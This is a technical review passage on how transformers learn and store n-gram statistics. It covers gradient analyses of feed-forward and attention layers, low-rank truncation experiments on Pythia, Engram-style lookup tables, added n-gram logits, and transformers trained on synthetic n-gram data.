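Chen and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about a simpler model that has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer side by side. The input at each position is the sum of an embedding of the current token and a separate embedding of the previous token, as if an earlier attention layer had already copied the previous token there. The embeddings are exactly orthogonal, all trainable weights start at zero, and apart from the trigger rule, every character is equally likely to come next.

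With all weights at zero, the model gives each of the N + 1 tokens the same probability. One gradient step with learning rate η_f then changes the feed-forward layer's logit for token k after the trigger by about:

η_f · (share of examples in which k came next − 1/(N + 1))

With N = 65 and α = 0.5, the noise token came next in half the examples, so its bracketed term is 0.5 − 0.015 = 0.485. The correct token differs between sequences, so each other token came next in about 0.8 per cent of examples, and its bracketed term is −0.007. The noise token therefore leads by about 0.49, or nearly α, times the learning rate.

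The attention layer receives the same error signal through a much weaker input. The weights that compute its attention scores are still zero, so it attends equally to all positions and its value matrix receives the average of all the embeddings. In a long sequence, about N tokens each have a weight of roughly 1/N in this average, so its squared length is about N × 1/N² = 1/N, compared with one for the current token's embedding. Since the effect of a gradient step on similar inputs is proportional to the input's squared length, the noise token's lead from attention is only about α/N, or 0.008, times the learning rate.

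The theorem also bounds the sampling error when the model sees m sequences of length T. Writing Δ for the noise token's lead and L for ln(2(N + 1)/δ), it states that, with probability 1 − δ:

feed-forward: |Δ − η_f · α| ≤ η_f · O(√(L/m))

attention: |Δ − η_v · α̂/N| ≤ η_v · O(√((1/(TN) + 1/N²) · L/m) + L/m)

Here η_v is the learning rate for the value matrix, and α̂ is close to α if noise tokens make up a small share of the sequence. For the feed-forward layer, the error is small compared with α once m is somewhat larger than L, and L grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For attention, the error term L/m has to be smaller than α/N, so m must grow roughly in proportion to N. Attention can still learn the association, but it needs many more sequences and a learning rate about N times as large.

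The second requirement may matter more in the experiment. Each training batch contained 512 sequences, several times N, so the attention values may have received a usable signal, but this is uncertain because the theorem doesn't specify its constants. Chen and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent, where a gradient 65 times smaller produces a step 65 times smaller. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Such an optimiser could remove much of the feed-forward layer's head start, leaving only its advantage in sample size.

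According to a second theorem, once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise token, the attention weights begin to favour positions just after a trigger, and among these the ones with the correct token. Chen and colleagues note that their argument for this depends on the noise token being rarer than ordinary tokens, and would give the opposite result if it were more frequent. This condition is awkward because generic words such as "the" are among the most frequent in English text.

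Other work supports this order of learning. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) studies a shallow transformer with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward output layer. On its main task, gradient descent learned the output layer before the attention weights. The paper also proves that this task can't be learned by taking a single step on the attention weights and then training the output layer.

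### Truncated layers in Pythia

Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in real language models using LASER, a method that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. LASER breaks a weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, keeps the largest ones and deletes the rest. Chen and colleagues also analysed a small linear model with two ordinary tokens and a noise token. They proved that the larger component alone comes to predict the correct token, while the noise prediction depends on the smaller one. This suggests how deleting the smaller components could remove a generic prediction without destroying everything else in the matrix.

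An experiment on Pythia 1B truncated the input matrix of one feed-forward layer to 1.25 per cent of its full rank. The table gives the next-token probabilities after "Madrid is located in".

| Next token | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

Some of the rise for "Spain" is automatic, since the probability lost by "the" and "a" is redistributed among the other tokens. If every other token had grown by the same factor, "Spain" would have reached 0.18, and "southern" and "northern" would have been close to their actual probabilities. "Spain" rose well above 0.18, so the truncation did more than delete two generic words.

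Chen and colleagues searched for the layer and the degree of truncation that worked best in each case. In the name task, the model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to".

| Model | Task | Layer truncated | Share of rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Name | 22 of 24 | 2% |
| Pythia 1B | Name | 11 of 16 | 0.8% |
| Pythia 1B | Country | 16 of 16 | 1.25% |
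| Pythia 1.4B | Country | 24 of 24 | 2.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Country | 32 of 32 | 4% |

None of these layers is early, and for the country task the best layer was always the last. In two families of larger models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, truncating layers 28 and 27 of 32, which are late but not last, improved accuracy on school mathematics problems when the prompt contained one or two worked examples, but reduced it with four or eight. The results support the view that feed-forward layers store generic continuations, but only for late layers.

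But these results are weak evidence against early storage. The search looked for truncations that improved the model's answers. If later layers need the first feed-forward layer to identify the current token, truncating that layer would make the answers worse even if it also stored bigrams such as "in the" and "to the". Truncating a late layer would disrupt less of the computation because fewer layers follow it.

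The changes during training could also reflect token frequency, a simpler explanation than bigrams. From about step 10 to step 1,000, Pythia 1B consistently predicted "the" in the name task, and it began to prefer the right name only after step 2,000. By step 14,000, the right name was 2.3 times as likely as "the" in the full model and 12.3 times as likely after truncation. But "the" is also the most common word overall, and Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia came closest to unigram and bigram predictions only between steps 64 and 256. At step 10, the model had probably learned little more than which tokens are frequent. Chen and colleagues checked 30 prepositions, alone and at the end of sentences, and "the" became a top prediction within about 10 steps in three Pythia models. Since "the" is a likely continuation in all these cases, they can't separate the two explanations. Inputs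 that end in "the" would separate them, because a second "the" hardly ever follows.

### The same table in an output matrix

A transformer doesn't need feed-forward layers to store bigram statistics. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a transformer with only attention layers and a final output matrix. Each token enters as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the output matrix has a separate entry for every pair of tokens. It can therefore hold a full bigram table, without the rank limit that restricts the zero-layer transformer described earlier.

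From zero weights, one gradient step with learning rate η sets this output matrix to exactly η times a centred bigram table. For a current token h, a next token x and a vocabulary of V tokens, the table's entries are:

B̄(h, x) = P(h) · P(x | h) − P(h)/V

The first term is how often the pair occurs, and the second makes each row add up to zero. If h makes up 10 per cent of the text and its continuations have the raw proportions of the four-token example at the start of this report, the row for h is 0.035, 0.005, −0.015 and −0.025. The other weights can't change yet, because they affect the logits through an output matrix that is still zero. Over the first few steps, the output matrix grows in proportion to η, the value matrices in proportion to η² and the attention weights in proportion to η⁴. Im and colleagues prove similar results for small random starting weights.

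The formula also has a consequence for smoothing. If the corpus has M tokens, then after s steps the logit of x after h is about c · (count(h followed by x) − count(h)/V), where c = sη/M. While the logits are small, the softmax turns this into:

P(x | h) ≈ (1/V) · (1 + c · (count(h followed by x) − count(h)/V))

Add-λ smoothing with a very large λ gives the same expression, with 1/λ in place of c. Such a network therefore approximates add-λ smoothing in its first training steps, with a λ that shrinks as training continues. Its predictions move away from uniform first for frequent histories, as in add-λ smoothing.

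The resemblance can't last, because these logits are proportional to probabilities, whereas a bigram model needs their logarithms. In the example row, the gap between a and b is three times the gap between c and d. With the logarithms of the add-one counts, the gap between a and b is slightly smaller than the gap between c and d. Further training has to correct these proportions, so we can't infer the final smoothing rule from the first steps.

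Im and colleagues tested the formula on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At the smaller of two learning rates, the cosine similarity between the output matrix and its predicted form stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes over the data, although the theorem's guarantee covers only about the first five steps. At the larger learning rate, all the matrices still had a similarity above 0.7 after 100 passes. These figures mainly reflect common words, because each row of the table is multiplied by its token's frequency.

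Removing the predicted component from the output matrix raised the second model's loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than the 8.01 from guessing uniformly among 3,000 words. Removing the corresponding component from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, and removing it from the attention weights made almost no difference. But every prediction in this model passes through the output matrix, so the large increase doesn't show that the matrix stores only bigrams.

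### Pythia's first feed-forward layer early in training

Im and colleagues also examined Pythia 1.4B, which does have feed-forward layers. They gave it one token at a time and recorded the vector after each layer, with and without that layer's feed-forward output. They checked whether the tokens with similar vectors were the ones their theory predicts. Early in training, the results agreed strongly with the theory throughout the network. Leaving out the feed-forward output made a noticeable difference only in the first layer.

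This is independent evidence that the first feed-forward layer does something unusual, and it doesn't depend on a trained mask. However, Im and colleagues compared the vectors with the predicted value matrix, not with the bigram table. In their theory, the value matrix combines bigrams with longer-range associations. For example, if "pond" often occurs somewhere before "fish", the value matrix maps "pond" towards the words that usually come directly before "fish". They only hypothesize that feed-forward layers play the same role early in training.

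The comparison also can't show what the vectors predict, because rotating them all together leaves their similarities unchanged but can completely change the logits. A first layer that only gave related tokens similar vectors could pass this test.

### What the architecture decides

In the small models, the location of the frequent continuations changes easily. The table lists where each model stored them, with "mixed" meaning that no single layer did.

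| Study | Feed-forward layers | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | One linear layer, after both attention layers | That layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Two non-linear layers | Second layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Linear, then non-linear | Second layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Non-linear, then linear | Mixed, mainly the first layer |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Attention output weights, in part |
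| Im and colleagues | None | Final output matrix |

In the mixed case, removing either feed-forward layer improved the correct prediction, and removing the first helped more. When both layers were non-linear, removing the first instead made the model predict noise. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. Without feed-forward layers, truncating the first attention layer's output weights to 5 per cent of their rank helped a little, but truncating to 1 per cent ruined the model, so the noise prediction was harder to separate from the rest. The last two models differ partly because Chen and colleagues froze the unembedding, whereas Im and colleagues trained the matrix that serves the same function.

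Training an ordinary language model can change the embeddings, unembeddings and feed-forward weights at once. If the feed-forward layers are linear and start near zero, and we ignore attention, the first gradient step writes the same bigram counts into all three. It moves each token's embedding towards the unembedding vectors of its likely continuations, moves those unembedding vectors towards the embedding, and adds the centred bigram table equally to every feed-forward layer. The starting sizes of the weights and the learning rates determine how much each change affects the prediction.

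The gradient argument therefore gives a reason for feed-forward layers to learn bigrams before attention does, but it doesn't explain the concentration in the first layer that Chang and Bergen found. Pythia's design may explain part of it. Its first feed-forward layer is the only one whose input contains no attention output, which Bietti and colleagues describe as mostly noise at the start of training. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's first feed-forward layer does receive attention output.

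Bietti et al. and Chen et al. froze both embedding tables, which left more of the bigram statistics for the feed-forward layers to learn than in a real model, where the embeddings can learn them too. Someone who wants a particular layer to store a bigram table could also freeze the embeddings, at least at the start of training, to keep them from learning the bigrams instead.

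## N-gram lookup tables added to the early layers

If ordinary early layers use part of their capacity for n-grams, a model that is given n-gram information directly should be able to use those layers for something else. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* with Engram, a set of lookup tables that researchers at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek added to a transformer. They argue that a standard model needs several layers of the word assembly described earlier to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales", although the name never changes and a single lookup could identify it.

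### How Engram looks up an n-gram

Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals, accents or spaces. For example, it gives the same number to "Apple" and " apple", which the tokeniser numbers separately. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23 per cent.

At each position, Engram then takes the last two tokens and the last three. A table with a row for every possible pair would need almost ten billion rows, so Engram uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to turn the token numbers into a row number in a much smaller table. There are eight tables for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own formula. Engram joins the 16 retrieved rows into one vector, e. Training adjusts the rows like any other weights.

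Hashing makes different n-grams share rows. The reported sizes imply about 2.3 million rows per table, so the 130 million distinct bigrams counted in the web text mentioned earlier would average about 57 per row. *TF-Engram* (2026) argues that this sharing makes the stored values ambiguous. A single row can't be read as the record of a single n-gram, but two bigrams that share a row in one table will almost never share a row in all eight, so the joined vector can still identify the bigram.

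Next, Engram computes a key and a value from e, and uses the key to decide how much of the value to add:

k = W_K · e, v = W_V · e

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

output = α · v

Here h is the current residual stream vector, d is its dimension, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. The sigmoid function σ gives a gate α between 0 and 1. Apart from learned scaling factors, the expression inside σ is √d times the cosine of the angle between h and k. With d = 2,560, as in the main model, a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.994 and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.006, so a slight mismatch between the retrieved vector and the context is enough to remove almost all of the retrieved vector's contribution. A short convolution then mixes in the results from a few earlier positions, and the model adds the total to the residual stream.

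Engram's n-gram names differ from those used so far. Its "2-gram" is the current token and the one before it, the history a trigram model uses to predict the next token. Its "3-gram" is the history a 4-gram model uses. Engram has no counterpart to the bigram table, because none of its lookups use the current token alone. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) adds such a lookup and finds no apparent harm to training, but doesn't isolate the lookup's effect.

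### An equal-sized model without the tables

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, most blocks replace the feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. The baseline had 72 experts in each of these blocks. The Engram model had 55, and its tables used the 5.7 billion parameters this saved. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

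The tables lowered the average surprisal on held-out text slightly, from 1.634 to 1.622, without adding parameters or computation. The gains on some benchmarks were larger. Scores rose from 50.9 to 55.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 57.4 to 60.4 on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. The score on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works, hardly changed (19.2 to 19.4). Cheng and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

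Engram's position in the network limits what the comparison can show about first feed-forward layers. The model has 30 blocks, with lookups at the start of blocks 2 and 15. Both models keep an ordinary feed-forward layer in block 1, which runs before the first lookup. To make room for the tables, the model with lookups has fewer experts in all the blocks after block 1, not just the early ones.

In a smaller experiment, Cheng and colleagues added 1.6 billion parameters of tables to a single block of a 12-block model, varying the position from block 1 to block 12. Block 2 gave the lowest loss, 1.770 compared with 1.808 without tables, and the benefit shrank progressively at later blocks. Block 1 was slightly worse than block 2, probably because the gate had no context yet for weighting the retrieved vector. The extra parameters explain part of the gain over the baseline but not the differences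 between positions, which show that information about the last two or three tokens is most useful near the start of the network.

### Predictions and representations in each layer

Cheng and colleagues used the logit lens to see how early in the network the models reach their predictions. They measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the model's final one. The divergence was lower with Engram, especially in the early blocks.

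They also compared the two models' internal vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same examples, regardless of how the vectors are rotated. For each Engram layer, they averaged the positions of the five most similar baseline layers, weighted by similarity. Layer 5 of the Engram model corresponded to roughly layer 12 of the baseline. They conclude that with the tables, the early layers no longer need to rebuild fixed local patterns, which has an effect similar to making the network deeper.

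The shift from layer 5 to layer 12 is large, but it comes from the last tokens of named entities, where a lookup of recent tokens should help most. The averaging also distorts the ends of the scale, though not layer 5. Even between two identical models, layer 1 would correspond to about layer 3 if nearby layers were the most similar, because no layers come before it. A second baseline, trained from different starting weights, would show how much the correspondence varies without any tables.

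Both measurements fit two explanations. The retrieved vector may contain likely continuations, as an n-gram model would, or it may identify the phrase so that the following layers can predict sooner. To tell these apart, one could multiply the value v by the unembedding for many pairs of tokens and compare the results with trigram counts. Cheng and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in the finished Engram model. Its scores on factual questions fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their original values, while its reading comprehension scores kept 81 to 93 per cent. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because many reading tests are multiple-choice. On RACE-Middle, which has four options per question, random guessing would get 30 per cent of the model's original score. They also warn that the model was never trained without its tables, so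 removing them disrupts whatever depends on them.

### Whether the tables relieve the early layers

An improvement from added n-gram information doesn't establish that ordinary early layers compute the same information. If they already computed it well and efficiently, the tables would be redundant. The tables may instead supply information that ordinary early layers largely lack, such as knowledge about rare names. Later layers would then receive better input, but the tables would not have replaced any work that early layers normally do.

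The two accounts have different implications for the remaining weights. If the tables take over work that the early layers would otherwise do, the Engram model's early feed-forward layers should have fewer neurons that detect n-grams, and its early attention heads should attend less to the preceding tokens. Cheng and colleagues offer only indirect evidence of this. They compared models that had equal loss before being trained on long texts. When several items were hidden in a long text, the Engram model found 97.0 per cent of them and the baseline found 84.2 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to attention no longer having to handle local patterns, but they did not measure where the heads attended.

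*Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) retrained an Engram-like image model with a table of fixed random numbers and concluded that most of the module's effect came from the additional pathway, not from the table's contents. The result may not hold for language, where n-grams repeat much more exactly, but the same control would be informative in a text model. Random rows can still label an n-gram, although they contain nothing about what follows it. If the model kept most of its gain with random rows, the tables would mainly be helping it recognise phrases.

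### Later tests of Engram

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, studied how to compress the tables of two newer models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses Engram in blocks 2 and 15 and also looks up the last four tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar module in block 2. Setting every table row to zero had these effects on accuracy, in per cent:

| Test | DeepSeek, intact | DeepSeek, zeroed | Qwen, intact | Qwen, zeroed |
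|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| NQ-open | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| CMMLU | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

The first three tests ask factual questions, and CMMLU is a Chinese exam covering many subjects. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept 83 per cent of its TriviaQA score, whereas the original Engram model kept only 29 per cent, so the amount of factual knowledge in the tables varies greatly between models. On PopQA, the answers remained well formed but were factually wrong. By contrast, GPT-2 Large produced only line breaks when Chang and Bergen removed its bigram subnetwork. The rest of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash evidently still handles the common local patterns that make text fluent.

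In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gates were also larger for rarely accessed rows. The pair of tokens ending in "The" retrieved rows accessed about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens, and its gate was 0.035. The three tokens of "Pianoplayers" retrieved rows accessed at most 15 times, with gates of 0.20 to 0.26.

Over 4,000 PopQA questions, rows with more than 1,000 accesses accounted for 32 per cent of the pair lookups in block 2, but only 3.8 per cent once Chen, Li and colleagues weighted each lookup by its squared gate and the size of the retrieved row. An n-gram model, by contrast, relies more on frequent histories, where its counts are most reliable, and has to fall back on shorter ones for rare names. PopQA over-represents rare names, but gates and frequency were also negatively correlated in ordinary English, Chinese and code, sometimes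 only very weakly.

The gate can also differ widely for the same n-gram. In block 15, the combined squared gates for "a good" were 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". An n-gram model that conditions only on "a good" would make the same prediction in both phrases.

Gates may behave differently in small models. Chen, Li and colleagues describe an Engram-style model, trained on only 82 million tokens, whose gates favoured frequent n-grams, though less so as training continued. Ordinary networks also learn common patterns first, so results from small models may not apply to large ones.

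An independent attempt to use the method failed. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, describes two language models he built alone. The larger has 10.2 billion parameters plus 1.77 billion in n-gram tables. After pretraining, the average gate value was at most 0.0031 at every point where the tables fed into the network. Deleting the tables from the larger model changed its loss on held-out text by less than 0.001.

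Vollmer suggests that the tables may be redundant because the first two layers already combine up to four neighbouring tokens by convolution, or that hash collisions might make the retrieved vectors too noisy. Collisions alone are an unconvincing explanation, because his tables had about 1.7 million rows each, not far below the 2.3 million in Engram. Redundancy would support the idea that early layers and lookup tables can do the same job, but Vollmer didn't train a version without the convolutions to test this.

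Vollmer's gate is another possible cause. It compares the residual stream with a fixed learned vector, so it can't respond to whether a particular retrieved vector fits the context. Engram's gate instead compares the residual stream with a key computed from the retrieved rows. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, removing this context-dependent gate was one of the three changes that increased the loss most.

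### Adding an n-gram model's scores at the output

Engram gives the network learned vectors, so any probabilities have to emerge in training. Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *N-gram Is Back*, used actual n-gram probabilities and added their logarithms to the network's logits z:

P = softmax(z + α · log P_ngram)

Here α is a fixed weight, unrelated to Engram's gate. If α is 1 and the n-gram model is already right, the network only has to give every token the same logit. Otherwise it learns the remainder. The n-gram model needs smoothing to avoid logits of minus infinity. Li and colleagues used a 5-gram model with Kneser–Ney smoothing, which subtracts a fixed amount from each count and gives the freed probability to predictions from shorter histories.

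The experiments used WikiText-103, about 101 million tokens of Wikipedia, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal. The 5-gram model alone had a perplexity of 116.4. Adding its scores to a GPT-2 model's, trained from scratch, lowered the perplexity from 22.2 to 21.3, and adding them to a second transformer's lowered it from 18.9 to 18.2. Directly averaging the probabilities of GPT-2 and the 5-gram model gave 60.2, probably because the 5-gram model had too much weight. With almost all the weight on GPT-2, the result would have stayed close to 22.2.

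The n-gram scores bypass every layer, so they can't help the network recognise words or phrases. The gain must come from the predictions themselves, and their content matters. Li and colleagues trained and tested the network on five kinds of text, including legal and medical documents, with a separate 5-gram model for each kind. The average perplexity fell from 40.9 to 35.3, close to the 34.4 they got by training a separate copy of GPT-2 further on each kind. Part of this gain arises because the choice of 5-gram model identifies the kind of text, which the ordinary GPT-2 had to infer.

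In translation, the n-gram scores helped most when Li and colleagues gradually removed them during training. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 33.3 without n-grams, 33.8 when the n-gram weight α was constant, and 34.0 when α fell to zero over the first 10,000 steps. The differences are small, but the network trained with a falling α outperformed the one trained without n-grams, even though neither used n-gram scores by the end. On a larger translation dataset the improvement was only 0.15 points, so much of the benefit may depend on having little training data.

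Li and colleagues didn't examine the networks' layers, but their method could provide a more direct test than Engram does. One could train two networks on the same text, one with bigram scores added to its output, and then search both for sparse bigram subnetworks as Chang and Bergen did. If early feed-forward layers normally learn bigrams because doing so lowers the loss, the network given those scores should have much weaker bigram subnetworks. Both searches would have to use the same embedding tables, since trained embeddings alone can explain much of the search's success.

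### Feed-forward layers that see only the current token

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, took the opposite approach and withheld context from the feed-forward layers. In their design, every feed-forward layer receives only the current token's embedding, as the first one does in Pythia:

output of block = x + Attn(x) + FF(token embedding)

After training, one can replace each layer with a lookup table that has one row per token. The model still uses context, but only through attention. The results table gives perplexities after training on 50 billion tokens of web text from the C4 corpus. The "active" parameter count excludes the feed-forward weights that lookup tables can replace.

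| Feed-forward layers | Total parameters | Active parameters | C4 | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 737M | 737M | 19.73 | 25.49 |
| Current token only | 737M | 245M | 22.08 | 29.98 |
| Current token only | 1,208M | 402M | 20.93 | 27.26 |
| Ordinary | 265M | 265M | 23.19 | 32.22 |

At the same total size, withholding context raised perplexity by 12 per cent on C4 and 18 per cent on WikiText-2. The context-free model still closed about a third of the gap between the small and large ordinary models on C4. Token-by-token tables can therefore do some, but far from all, of what feed-forward layers do. Jaiswal and colleagues recovered most of the loss in a 1-billion-parameter model by moving three eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a linear layer that reads the residual stream.

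Removing a single layer had the largest effect in the first few blocks and much less later on. In an ordinary model, both early and late feed-forward layers mattered more than those in the middle. The larger effect of early context-free layers may be due to their position rather than a natural suitability for storing token statistics. All the context-free layers receive the same input, so any of them could add the same vector directly to the final prediction, but an early layer can also influence all the attention layers after it.

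It is also unclear to what extent the tables contain bigram predictions. In the first layer, similar tokens, such as personal names or places, activated similar sets of neurons. Jaiswal and colleagues also halved the output of all feed-forward layers. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 36 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell only from 52 to 50 per cent. They conclude that these layers matter more for recall than for reasoning, but WinoGrande has two options per question, so the intact model's accuracy was already close to chance.

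The design allows a much more direct measurement, since each table's contribution to the logits could be compared with bigram counts for the whole vocabulary. Separating the early layers' role from that of the later layers would also require models in which only the first few feed-forward layers lose access to context.

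## Transformers trained on data from a known n-gram model

In natural text, nobody knows the true probability of the next token. If a network's prediction differs from the corpus counts, the network may be wrong, or it may have corrected an unreliable count. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by writing an n-gram model, generating text from it and training a transformer on that text. They can then compare the transformer's predictions with the n-gram model's known probabilities. If the transformer fails to recover the n-gram model, either transformers can't represent it or training doesn't find it.

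### A transformer that reproduces any n-gram model

*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that gives every text exactly the same probability as that model does. In theory, then, limits on what transformers can represent do not stop them from learning n-gram models. The paper's main construction needs one transformer block with n−1 attention heads.

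The attention heads retrieve the history, one token per head. Each token enters as a one-hot vector for its identity, plus numbers that encode its position. At position t, the head's query is (√(1/t), √(1−1/t)). A head that looks h positions back gives each position j the key (√(1/(j+h)), √(1−1/(j+h))). All these vectors have length one, so the inner product is largest when the query and key are equal, which happens only at j = t − h (position 9 when t = 10 and h = 1). The construction uses hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, so the head returns only that token's identity.

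The feed-forward layer works out which history these tokens form. It has one neuron for every possible history. The neuron adds up the n−1 entries that should equal 1 if its history is present, and subtracts n−2:

neuron = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁ − (n − 2))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a trigram model, a neuron outputs 2 − 1 = 1 if both tokens match its history and 0 otherwise, so only the neuron for the current history is active.

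The output matrix has one column for each history, which holds the log-probability of every next token. The active neuron selects its column, and the softmax turns that column into the n-gram model's distribution.

In this construction, the feed-forward layer detects n-grams but stores no statistics about what follows them. This division is partly arbitrary, because an ordinary transformer has two matrices after the neurons, W_out and the unembedding, and only their product has to equal the table of log-probabilities. The statistics could just as well be in W_out, as they are in the key-value description of the layer. A bigram model doesn't need the detection step, since the current token is the whole history, so the construction reduces to the zero-layer transformer of Elhage and colleagues.

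The construction is also far too large for real vocabularies. With 50,000 tokens, a trigram model would need 2.5 billion neurons, compared with 3,072 in each layer of the smallest GPT-2. Svete and Cotterell note that a more compact version may exist, but that the final vector needs about as many dimensions as there are symbols if the table has no structure to exploit.

They also give two other constructions. One uses n−1 blocks with a single head each, and each block adds one more earlier token. The other uses one head in one block. The head records the positions of each symbol as decimal digits, which a deeper feed-forward network decodes. They conclude that there is no canonical way to tell from individual components, such as the positions a head attends to, whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model.

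Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Svete and Cotterell conjecture that such models can still approximate an n-gram model when the average text length is finite. However, the spread of attention could distort the probabilities. If each of the two heads in the trigram construction puts only 90 per cent of its weight on the right token, the correct neuron has a value of 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, while the others stay at zero. All the log-probabilities then shrink by a fifth, and raw estimates of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.55, 0.32 and 0.13. This resembles smoothing, but the change doesn't depend on how often the history occurred, and a continuation with probability zero would stay at zero.

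### Two kinds of random source

In a second study, *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) examined what transformers learn through training. They generated random n-gram models and sampled 50,000 training strings from each, averaging about 40 symbols per string. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and 500,000 to 4 million parameters for ten passes over the data.

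The training data came from two kinds of n-gram source. In the independent kind, each history has its own next-symbol distribution, drawn at random independently of the others. In the shared kind, each symbol has a random vector of 16 numbers. The source concatenates the vectors of the last n−1 symbols and multiplies the result by a random matrix to get the logits, so histories with symbols in common tend to have similar continuations.

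They measured the KL divergence from the source to the trained model over whole strings, using 30,000 test strings absent from the training set. Because the divergence adds up over a string, dividing by 40 gives the approximate error per prediction. The figures are estimates, so they can be slightly negative.

For comparison, they estimated each source by counting, with and without smoothing, and reported the best result. They also trained a feed-forward n-gram model, which looks up a vector for each of the last n−1 symbols and passes the joined vectors through one hidden layer of 512 neurons. This model is much like a transformer's feed-forward layer that receives the history directly instead of through attention. The table shows the divergences for independent sources with 16 symbols.

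| n | Possible histories | Counting | Feed-forward n-gram model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1.86 | 40.00 | 10.98 |
| 6 | 1,048,576 | 50.35 | 90.01 | 86.38 |

The transformer recovered the bigram sources as accurately as the experiment could measure. This is the case closest to the claim about first feed-forward layers, but it was an easy test. The training text has about two million symbols, so each of the 16 histories occurred about 125,000 times on average. With that much data, every reasonable smoothing rule gives almost the same probabilities. By contrast, the model that Nguyen restricted to one token of context differed from the counts mainly on rare tokens.

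The result also doesn't show where the transformer stored the table. The input and output embeddings were separate and had more than a hundred dimensions for 16 symbols, so their product could have represented any bigram table without a feed-forward layer.

With n = 4, counting n-grams came close to matching the source model, but the transformer did not. Lack of data or capacity is unlikely to explain the gap, because each history still occurred almost 500 times on average and the full table has only about 65,000 entries, far fewer than the transformer has parameters. Training was short, with at most about 3,900 updates, and a longer run might have closed much of the gap.

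With n = 6, each history occurred about twice on average, and even counting did badly. The transformer learned very little, with a divergence of 86.4 per string. For sources of this kind, giving all 16 symbols the same probability would produce a divergence of roughly 64 per string in natural logarithms, or 92 in base-2 logarithms. The transformer therefore did worse than uniform prediction if its score is in natural logarithms, and only slightly better if it is in base 2.

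### What shared parameters change

At the same size, with n = 6 and 16 symbols, the transformer's divergence was 86.38 on independent sources and 3.68 on shared ones. The feed-forward model's divergence fell from 90.01 to 1.63. Counting's divergence also fell, from 50.35 to 3.11, even though counting makes no use of similarities between different symbols, so the shared sources must also be easier in some other way. Perhaps their text contains fewer distinct histories, or depends less on the oldest symbols.

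Larger shared sources separate the methods more clearly:

| n | Symbols | Counting | Feed-forward n-gram model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2.11 | 1.14 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 256 | 5.00 | 2.17 | 5.63 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.72 | 5.96 | 9.52 |
| 8 | 256 | 67.64 | 9.06 | 16.89 |
| 12 | 64 | 58.17 | 7.71 | 14.73 |
| 12 | 256 | 89.90 | 11.20 | 33.99 |

Svete and colleagues conclude that counting does better on independent sources and transformers do better on shared ones. On these shared sources, however, the transformer did better only for long histories, and counting was slightly better at n = 4 and n = 6. The feed-forward n-gram model, which is also designed for n-gram sources, beat the transformer at every size in the table. In a variant with more parameters, where each combination of symbol, position and continuation has its own random number, the transformer beat counting at every size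 tested, including n = 4.

The network's advantage on long histories makes sense because there is relatively little to learn. With n = 12 and 256 symbols, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible histories, but only about 11,000 random numbers determine all their continuations. Every training symbol carries some information about these numbers, so a network can predict well after a history that was not in its training data, provided that the symbols appeared there in other combinations. Counting has no data for a new history and has to fall back on a shorter one.

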